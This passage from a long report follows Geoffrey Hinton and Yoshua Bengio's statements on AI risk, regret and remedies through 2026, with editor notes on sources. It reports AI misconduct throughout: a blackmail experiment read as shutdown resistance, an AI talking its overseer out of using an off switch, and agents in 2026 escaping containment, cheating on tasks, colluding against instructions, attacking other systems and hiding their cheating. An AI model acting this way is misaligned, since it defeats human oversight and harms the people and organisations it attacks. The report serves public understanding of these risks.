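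Bengio was more hopeful about governments. He told the Public Policy Forum in 2026 that they "can move very quickly" when they understand that a risk is big. He cited the international agreements on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and conceded that progress on climate change was incomplete. The ozone agreement is the most encouraging example, but it succeeded partly because industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. If Scientist AI worked, it might make an agreement on AI easier in the same way, so Bengio's hope for governments depends partly on whether the method works.

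In the same interview, he said he felt responsible in the sense that he would feel bad if he did not use his advantages to help bring about a better world. He could still carry out that duty, and he sounded much calmer about it than in 2023, when he compared himself to someone who learns that he has been building a bomb.

### Why Hinton gave up on control

In April 2025 Hinton was still warning about AI without proposing a solution. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he compared people to the owner of a "really cute tiger cub" and said they should worry unless they could be very sure that the cub would not want to kill them when it grew up.

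Hinton offered a remedy on 12 August at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent* that companies hoped to keep people "dominant" and AI systems "submissive", and that Hinton said this would not work because the systems would be much smarter than people and would find ways around any restraint. He suggested that the systems might control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old with sweets.

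Hinton gave his reasons more fully in the interview with Zhao, published that December, in which he also denied feeling guilty. Like Bengio, he thought an agent would resist being turned off because that would stop it from reaching its goals, and he cited the blackmail experiment as an early sign of this. He thought an emergency off switch would fail because the AI could persuade the person in charge of the switch not to use it, by telling them that the electricity would fail and people would starve if it stopped running.

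Hinton concluded that developers cannot stop a superintelligence from being able to take over, so they must make it not want to. He knew of only one case in which a much less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. Evolution made the mother unable to bear the baby's crying, rewarded her for looking after it and made her care about it. Hinton wanted developers to build AI that cared more about people than about itself.

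Hinton told Zhao that he had held this view for only a few months, but he had already used the example in 2015, when Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control an AI. He mentioned babies and their parents then as an exception that biology had made possible. By 2025 he was treating the exception as something engineers might copy.

Hinton thought an AI that cared about people would keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code. He said most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer. But an AI that cared about something else would protect that goal just as firmly, so developers would have to get the care right before the system was capable enough to resist correction. By October 2026 Hinton was questioning whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel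 Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

Hinton also did not know how to create this care. He told Zhao that developers should choose training data more carefully, and compared current practice to teaching a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. He did not think better data would solve the whole problem. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports that he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" at a conference in Toronto on 30 April 2026.

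### Objections to AI mothers

The day after Hinton's talk in Las Vegas, his friend Fei-Fei Li, who had led the ImageNet project, told CNN that motherhood was "the wrong way to frame it", as Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports. Hinton thought he was opposing a male fantasy in which a technology executive gives orders to a brilliant assistant, "probably female", and takes the credit. But his alternative still gives the work of caring to a woman. He could drop the word "maternal" without losing much, because his argument requires a carer who puts a weaker being first, and fathers can do that too.

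Even if Hinton's proposal works, AI would always make many decisions for people, as a mother does for her baby. Most babies eventually grow up and take charge of their own lives, but under his proposal people never would. According to one of his slides in Toronto, the AI would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Hinton would accept this because he thinks the alternative is for AI to replace people, but anyone who believes that people can keep control has good reason to refuse. Bengio's guardrail would leave the decisions to people.

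The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked a different part of the argument after Hinton spoke at the Sana AI Summit in New York on 21 May 2026 (Sana, 2026). Hinton had said that companies were creating new beings and should make sure those beings cared about people. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Marcus replied that researchers were creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. On this view, the fact that a model writes like a loving mother is not evidence that anything inside it resembles love.

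Hinton believes that AI systems already have subjective experiences. He asked Zhao to imagine a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Somebody secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, so the arm points to the wrong place when the chatbot tries to point at an object. When told about the prism, the chatbot says it had "the subjective experience" that the object was off to one side. Hinton argues that it would be using the phrase just as people do. He may be right, but a system only needs to be able to describe its own mistake to use the phrase correctly, so Marcus could agree with Hinton about the phrase and still deny that the chatbot feels anything.

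Hinton has better evidence against the claim that language models merely memorise text. He told Zhao that a model trained on the moves of a game, without being shown the board, in effect learns a model of the board. So a network can learn something about the world that text describes, but Hinton's proposal also requires it to care about people.

An agent that blackmails an engineer does the same damage whether or not it feels anything, so Lichtenberg is wrong to suggest that much of the urgency disappears if AI systems are not beings. Marcus's objection is a much more serious problem for Hinton's remedy. Hinton expects an AI mother to protect her own instincts because she really cares, but if the system has only learned to produce caring language, nobody can assume it will keep protecting people in situations unlike its training.

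### Hinton's hope and sadness

Hinton told Zhao that for a while he couldn't see a good scenario, but now he could. He said he was "quite hopeful", though he described success only as a possibility and said that nobody really knew what would happen. Bengio went further a month later, saying he was "very confident". According to Storyboard18, Hinton told CNN on 28 December 2025, two days before Zhao published the interview, that he was more worried than before because AI had developed faster than he expected and had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people. The two statements are compatible, since he saw a possible solution but thought there was less time to carry it out.

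Hinton's estimate of the danger hardly changed. Asked in Toronto about his usual figure of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction, he said that "optimistically" he thought it was less than 15 per cent, which is the middle of his old range. He had always treated such numbers as guesses.

On 20 January 2026, five days after Bengio's optimistic interview appeared, the BBC programme Newsnight broadcast a much sadder interview with Hinton. He said he was "very sad" that he had put his life "into developing this stuff", because AI was now extremely dangerous and people were not taking the dangers seriously enough. NDTV's *'Makes Me Very Sad'* reported that he regretted the technology, but the word "regret" does not appear in the remarks it quotes. As in 2023, journalists reported regret when he had expressed a more limited feeling. According to Stellar Moments, he said no when asked whether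 he would undo his work, and repeated that others would have developed AI without him.

The remark about his life is still better evidence of agent-regret than anything he told Zhao, because it is about his own part in AI as well as the danger. He was also sad about how other people were responding, which no technical proposal could change by itself.

Hinton was often cheerful in person. A photographer who visited him at home in Toronto for *New Heroes: Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a profile published that May, found him funny and a little mischievous. He kept joking when the conversation turned to AI, but the photographer also sensed "real concern" and had "no sense that he regretted the work". This is one visitor's impression, from a series that celebrates its subjects, but it fits what Hinton had said since 2023 about his decisions. A week later, at the Sana summit, he replied "Oppenheimer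 never got the Nobel Prize in physics" when someone asked how he compared with Oppenheimer.

### What Hinton expected of companies and governments

Hinton had little hope that the companies would adopt his idea. At the summit he said that developers could still make AI that cared about people, "but nobody's putting much effort into that". He thought competition was rewarding the smartest systems, much as evolution had rewarded loyalty to one's own tribe and cruelty to others. He thought the result would probably be AI that was not nice to people. He told Zhao that most leaders of AI companies knew the risks and wanted to reduce them but were in a very difficult position. He excluded Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whom he called irresponsible.

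Hinton had also joined Bengio in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, BetaKit reports, although he had refused to sign the much milder pause letter in 2023. He does not seem to have expected a ban, since he told his Toronto audience that AI was too useful for people to stop making it more powerful.

He was more hopeful about governments, as he had been in 2023, because none of them wants AI to take over. He now proposed that they cooperate by each setting up a research institute with access to their country's smartest AI. The institutes would test ways to keep AI from wanting to take control and share the ones that worked, without revealing how their countries' best systems were built. Hinton thought China, some European countries, Singapore and South Korea could begin. He did not expect the United States to join while Donald Trump was president.

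One objection to Hinton's earlier hopes was that countries would not adopt safety methods that slowed them down, and this plan partly answers it. Hinton told Zhao that making AI benevolent is "more or less independent" of making it smarter, so a country could share its safety methods without losing its lead. But if training an AI to care about people made it slower to develop or less useful, each country would want its rivals to adopt the shared method first.

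"More hopeful" therefore describes Bengio in early 2026 fairly well, if it refers to his method. It describes Hinton only in the sense that he could now imagine a good outcome. He had no method for reaching it, and he thought the companies best placed to find one were barely looking.

<!-- Note to editor: S10 and S15 were labelled "WNYC Studios" but are a profile on explorers.com and the summary site Stellar Moments, so the text names them as such. The Newsnight date, the trillion-dollar figure and Hinton's answer about undoing his work rest on Stellar Moments alone and need checking against the BBC recording. The two-part design of Scientist AI comes from general knowledge of the 2025 paper, which is not among the researcher's pages. Marcus is the only cognitive scientist whose objection the pages report, and no page has Hinton calling himself "more optimistic". -->

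## Since the summer of 2026: renewed alarm and open self-reproach

During 2026, AI agents at leading companies escaped their makers' control, and some attacked other organisations' computer systems. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about loss of control for more than three years, and by September journalists, senators and diplomats wanted to hear from them. Bengio blamed himself more openly than before. Hinton wondered aloud whether people would have been better off without AI, a judgement about the technology rather than his own conduct.

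### Bengio at the United Nations

The news agency AFP interviewed Bengio on 15 September and published the interview the next day. BNN Bloomberg ran it as *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), a headline that shortens his words. He had said there was a reason that companies "are saying this is going too fast, that we're losing control". He attributed this view to the companies but agreed with it, so the headline is fairer to him than the 2023 headlines were. "People like me have been expecting this for a long time," he added. He told AFP that one extreme "could be the destruction of humanity", but that the shutdown of a banking system would also be "very, very serious".

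Bengio went further in a television interview broadcast on 20 September. *Un des pionniers de l'IA dit qu'il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026) reports his view that the summer's events clearly showed companies were building AIs with goals of their own that their developers did not intend. His explanation supports a narrower claim. He said the agents were trying to solve a particular task and were ready to sacrifice other aims, such as behaving well and staying in confinement, to finish it. An agent that ignores the limits on its task has not necessarily acquired a new goal. LeCun had given a similar account of the facts, describing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July as doing what people had asked them to do.

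The distinction matters because clearer instructions might restrain an agent that cuts corners, but not one pursuing a different goal. Bengio answers this well when he says that some agents colluded against explicit instructions. If they did, clearer wording would not have been enough, however one describes their goals.

That month he also spoke to officials, executives and researchers at the UN's headquarters in New York. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times report, he said serious danger arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough ability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act. He thought it "almost certain that there will be AIs smart enough to go through our defenses" if AI keeps improving and nobody solves alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match people's intentions. He believes people can solve alignment, so he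 was not predicting that AIs would get through.

Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three leading AI companies spoke at the same meeting. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), published on his website, describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies of a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

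The companies had told governments they were locked in a race and would slow down if they could. Bengio said "they can", called the race "the product of choices", and added that nobody should count on the companies to slow down.

He repeated his 2023 proposal for licences and made some new proposals. Companies would have to carry liability insurance and report accidents through a shared system with a common definition of an AI incident. They would also have to satisfy independent experts that a system was safe to train, as well as safe to release. The training requirement matters because agents had escaped while companies were still testing them, before rules about finished products would apply.

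Bengio ended by comparing the world to a car speeding into dense fog, with his children and grandson beside him. He told the council that he was "no different from any other parent or grandparent", but did not mention that he had helped to develop AI.

### The letter of 8 October

Bengio did discuss his own part in an open letter, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), which the AI publication Transformer published on 8 October. Frontier companies are those that build the most advanced systems. He addressed the letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and wrote to his former students as someone who had failed them. He seems to have written much of it in September, about a week after he spoke to diplomats at the Security Council as a worried grandfather, since he dates that meeting to "last week".

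He writes that for a long time he "couldn't face the fact that my work — my life's work — could do harm". In August 2023 he had protested that he never told the BBC he felt lost over his life's work, but here he uses the phrase "life's work" himself. The letter still does not confirm the BBC's headline, because it describes a man who had been too comfortable before 2023, not one who had lost his way that year.

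Bengio says he fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. In his 2023 essay he had already admitted to looking the other way. In the letter he adds that he "minimized the arguments" of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe. That is a more serious admission, because a professor who plays down a warning also influences his students and his field. It is also easier to check, because his colleagues can say whether he dismissed their arguments.

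Bengio also recalls telling himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that other people would find solutions in time. Hinton's usual excuse, by contrast, is that somebody else would have built the technology. Bengio's excuse fails because nobody makes AI safe if every capable researcher leaves the work to others.

Bengio then wonders whether people would be "better off" today if he and his colleagues had heeded the early warnings. He does not say what heeding them would have meant. If they had started safety research ten years sooner, people would very probably be better off. The answer is much less clear if they had abandoned deep learning, because the world would also have lost its benefits. Bengio admits that he did not listen, but he does not say he wishes he had never done the research.

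### How he can be more alarmed and more confident

In the same letter Bengio says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, which plans to raise billions more. Press reports put the grant at $300 million, almost certainly because they count in Canadian dollars. He writes that he has "never been more confident" that "we" are heading for AI that people can control.

This is startling in a letter in which he also says the companies may be pushing humanity towards the brink. It is less so if "we" means LawZero and groups like it, not humanity as a whole. That is the most likely reading, because the sentence follows his account of LawZero's money.

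He can also be more confident about a solution while becoming more worried about the outcome, because a safe method has to work and companies then have to adopt it before an irreversible accident. The figures below are invented.

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the safe method works | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that companies adopt it in time, if it works | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of success | 25% | 20% |

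Someone with these beliefs would have good reason both to say in October that he had never been more confident in the method and to be more alarmed than in January. Bengio's own words fit this pattern, since he says that LawZero and others like it lack "time, and people like you". He had also grown less hopeful about governments. Early in 2026 he said they could move very quickly once they understood a risk, but in the letter he does not expect enough regulation in time.

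The self-reproach is about the past, so it does not conflict with hope for the future. The hope may even strengthen it. If safe AI is possible, researchers could have started working toward it years ago, and Bengio was among the people best able to do so.

It is less clear how much his confidence should reassure anyone else. The grant shows that two governments think his idea is worth trying, but not that it works, and LawZero had yet to release a product. Bengio has also written about how easily he once believed what he needed to believe, and he now has a similar need to believe in LawZero.

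### What he asks of people at the companies

Bengio says he is not passing judgement on those who stay at frontier companies. He concedes that they have "real reasons to continue", above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. He says he is asking them for "something smaller, and harder", which is to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the effort. But, as the letter's title indicates, he also thinks that people who truly put safety first should leave. He is open about having an interest in this advice, since he is recruiting for LawZero and similar groups.

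He mainly argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a safety researcher who stays may do little more than make that model easier to defend.

Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier, on how people who stay see their position. Coxon told Time that colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. He called this fatalism. It is also a serious argument, because if the careful people leave and the race goes on, less careful people will do their jobs.

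By MacAskill's method, which subtracts what a replacement would achieve, Bengio's advice seems to suit some people better than others. A typical safety engineer would do more good by moving to a small non-profit, which may find nobody comparable, because a rich company with many applicants can probably hire someone nearly as good. But the letter's title makes no exception for the few employees who may be able to delay a dangerous release or expose a failure that managers would rather hide, and whom a company might replace with someone more compliant.

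Bengio himself still gains from working with people who stayed. On 28 September, ten days before the letter appeared, he and Hinton published a paper on what might happen if AI takes over AI research. Their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). The paper describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems write code and design experiments that produce better AI systems. It calls the evidence preliminary and lists limits such as computing power, data and training time, which people who run frontier laboratories know more about than anyone outside.

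Each American company says it must win because only it can be trusted, and all of them say China must not get there first. Bengio rejects both claims because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build AI safely. He compares the situation to 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. Employees can leave the AI race without waiting for a treaty, but one resignation will not slow it much, so the appeal depends on many people acting at about the same time.

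### Hinton's year or two

On 16 September, the day of LawZero's grant, Hinton addressed a closed briefing for US senators, led by Senator Bernie Sanders according to KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). On a podcast of 6 October he spoke of one or two years, and on 13 October Constantin quoted him as saying that people had "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" they were creating.

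Huxiu points out that Hinton was using these figures to describe the time left to prepare, not to forecast that AI would destroy humanity within two years. He feared that AI would soon speed up its own development and leave lawmakers no time to catch up. The briefing had made him slightly more hopeful about Congress, though he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried.

In an interview with the Atlantic that Ma quotes, Hinton illustrated the danger with an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people want less carbon dioxide so they can live in a better world. Greater intelligence would therefore prevent some disasters caused by misunderstanding, but a system can fully understand what people want and still not care. Hinton said that the main concern of today's systems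 is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being.

Hinton wanted AI companies to face something like the rules for new medicines, which require a company to satisfy independent reviewers before it sells a drug. He said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and he had no objection to people getting rich from AI. Several companies had backed a call from Anthropic to slow down, which Hinton thought was better than nothing but not enough without outside testing.

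On 13 October, the day he answered Jensen Huang in the Guardian, Hinton signed an open letter with Bengio and about 400 other scientists. Constantin reports that they wanted an international organisation to write standards for containing AI models capable of hacking, and to record each failure. Hinton had given one reason for such standards on the podcast a week earlier, saying that a model stored on a disk does nothing and that the danger begins when a company runs it, even if only to test it.

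The proposal is modest by both men's standards, and LeCun, who had complained about leaky sandboxes, could support most of it. But it fits poorly with Hinton's belief that no restraint will hold a superintelligence. On his view, better containment can only give people more time to find a way to make AI care about them.

### "Better off never developing it"

TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* (2026) takes its headline from a remark Hinton made in early November. The article also reports that he thinks there is still time, and that he fears AI could create a huge gap between rich and poor and tear society apart.

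The remark is conditional and compares a world with AI to one in which nobody developed it. Hinton could make that comparison without thinking that he had acted wrongly because, on his account, AI would exist even without his work. That is also why he could be sad in January about having put his life into AI and still say that he would not undo his work.

Some journalists again made the remark stronger. A Brazilian report, *Pioneiro da IA diz que mundo estaria melhor sem inteligência artificial* (Antonelli, 2026), drops the "might" from its headline, so that Hinton says the world would be better without AI. A French article, *Geoffrey Hinton, le « parrain » de l'IA* (2026), keeps the doubt in its headline but describes him in its summary as expressing regrets.

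The idea was not new either. MIT Sloan reported in May 2023 that Hinton thought it might be rational to stop developing AI, though naive to expect it. That November he told the New Yorker it was "not unreasonable" to think people would be better off without the technology. In October 2023 he told 60 Minutes that he had no regrets because of AI's enormous potential, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023). That reason had since weakened, because someone who suspects that people might be better off without AI can no longer rely as much on its benefits. His other defence, that the decision was wise given what he knew, does not depend on how things turn out.

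Hinton still used AI in his own work. On the October podcast he described discussing with GPT a new idea about the wake-sleep algorithm, a training method he had worked on thirty years before. GPT found a problem, suggested an experiment, ran it and produced results in minutes. A graduate student would have needed about a week. He compared it to having a very clever student, and he thought young people who refused to use AI because of its risks were making a mistake. He apparently still found the prospect of discovery "too sweet", as he had admitted in 2015.

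In the interview behind the November headlines, he also said, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He was thinking of an AI attack that causes a massive loss of electric power or brings down the financial system, not necessarily a nuclear accident. Three weeks earlier, he had said in response to Huang that he was not predicting anything specific, but this forecast is specific, and people will know by the end of 2027 whether it was right.

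Hinton said that people could recover from such a disaster, and that it might make world leaders "sit up and take notice". This view partly agrees with LeCun's case for calm, which is that AI will fail in small ways first, so engineers can learn from the failures. Hinton now expected at least one recoverable failure before any takeover, but he was much less sure that anybody would learn from it.

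Hinton told the Guardian that he was not a "doomer". In an interview for Channel 4 News, published on 20 November, Kennedy asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind. "I think there is a significant chance of that," he replied, adding that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not making nearly enough effort. He also raised the choice that Bengio had put to his former students, asking whether you would work for a company that worries more about safety than its rivals or "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy places him firmly on the side of slowing down, but she quotes him only asking the question.

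Four days later, CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). Bengio had been confident in the letter about his own path to safe AI, but in the CBS headline he was warning about the path everyone else was taking.

### The words of 2023 and of 2026

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton on his own part | "Slight regrets", maybe, over a decision that was wise at the time | "Very sad" to have put his life into AI, but would not undo it |
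| Hinton on AI itself | "Not unreasonable" to think people would be better off without it | "It might be" that they would have been |
| Hinton on what to do | A pause is "completely unrealistic", so spend as much on safety as on development | Independent tests before release, and containment standards |
| Bengio on his own part | "Wrong and short-sighted" to ignore possible harm | Played down colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved |
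| Bengio on the prospects | The situation "looks desperate for humanity" | "Never been more confident" in a path to safe AI, but the world is racing towards "huge dangers" |
| Bengio on what to do | Pause for six months, and license the most capable systems | License them, and leave the companies that build them |

Hinton's account of his own conduct hardly changed in three years. He became sadder about the result and more specific about laws, but he never withdrew his claim that he had acted reasonably. Bengio's views changed more. He blamed himself for more of his past than he had in 2023, but he was also more hopeful about his own research.

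They also came to judge the companies differently. Asked in October about a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development of the most advanced AI, Hinton gave the plan an A and Amodei's courage in proposing it an A-plus, Huxiu reports. Two days later Bengio wrote that Amodei and other chief executives had often spoken about the risk but had not done enough. He noted that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had given speeches very like his own at the Security Council. He did not think they were behaving as if they believed they had a choice.

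<!-- Note to editor: S16 was labelled "박" but is a Huxiu article, so the text names it as such. The researcher's pages hold no direct replies to Bengio's letter from staff who stayed, so their case rests on Coxon's account and on Bengio's own concessions. Only the headline and opening of the CBS interview were available. -->
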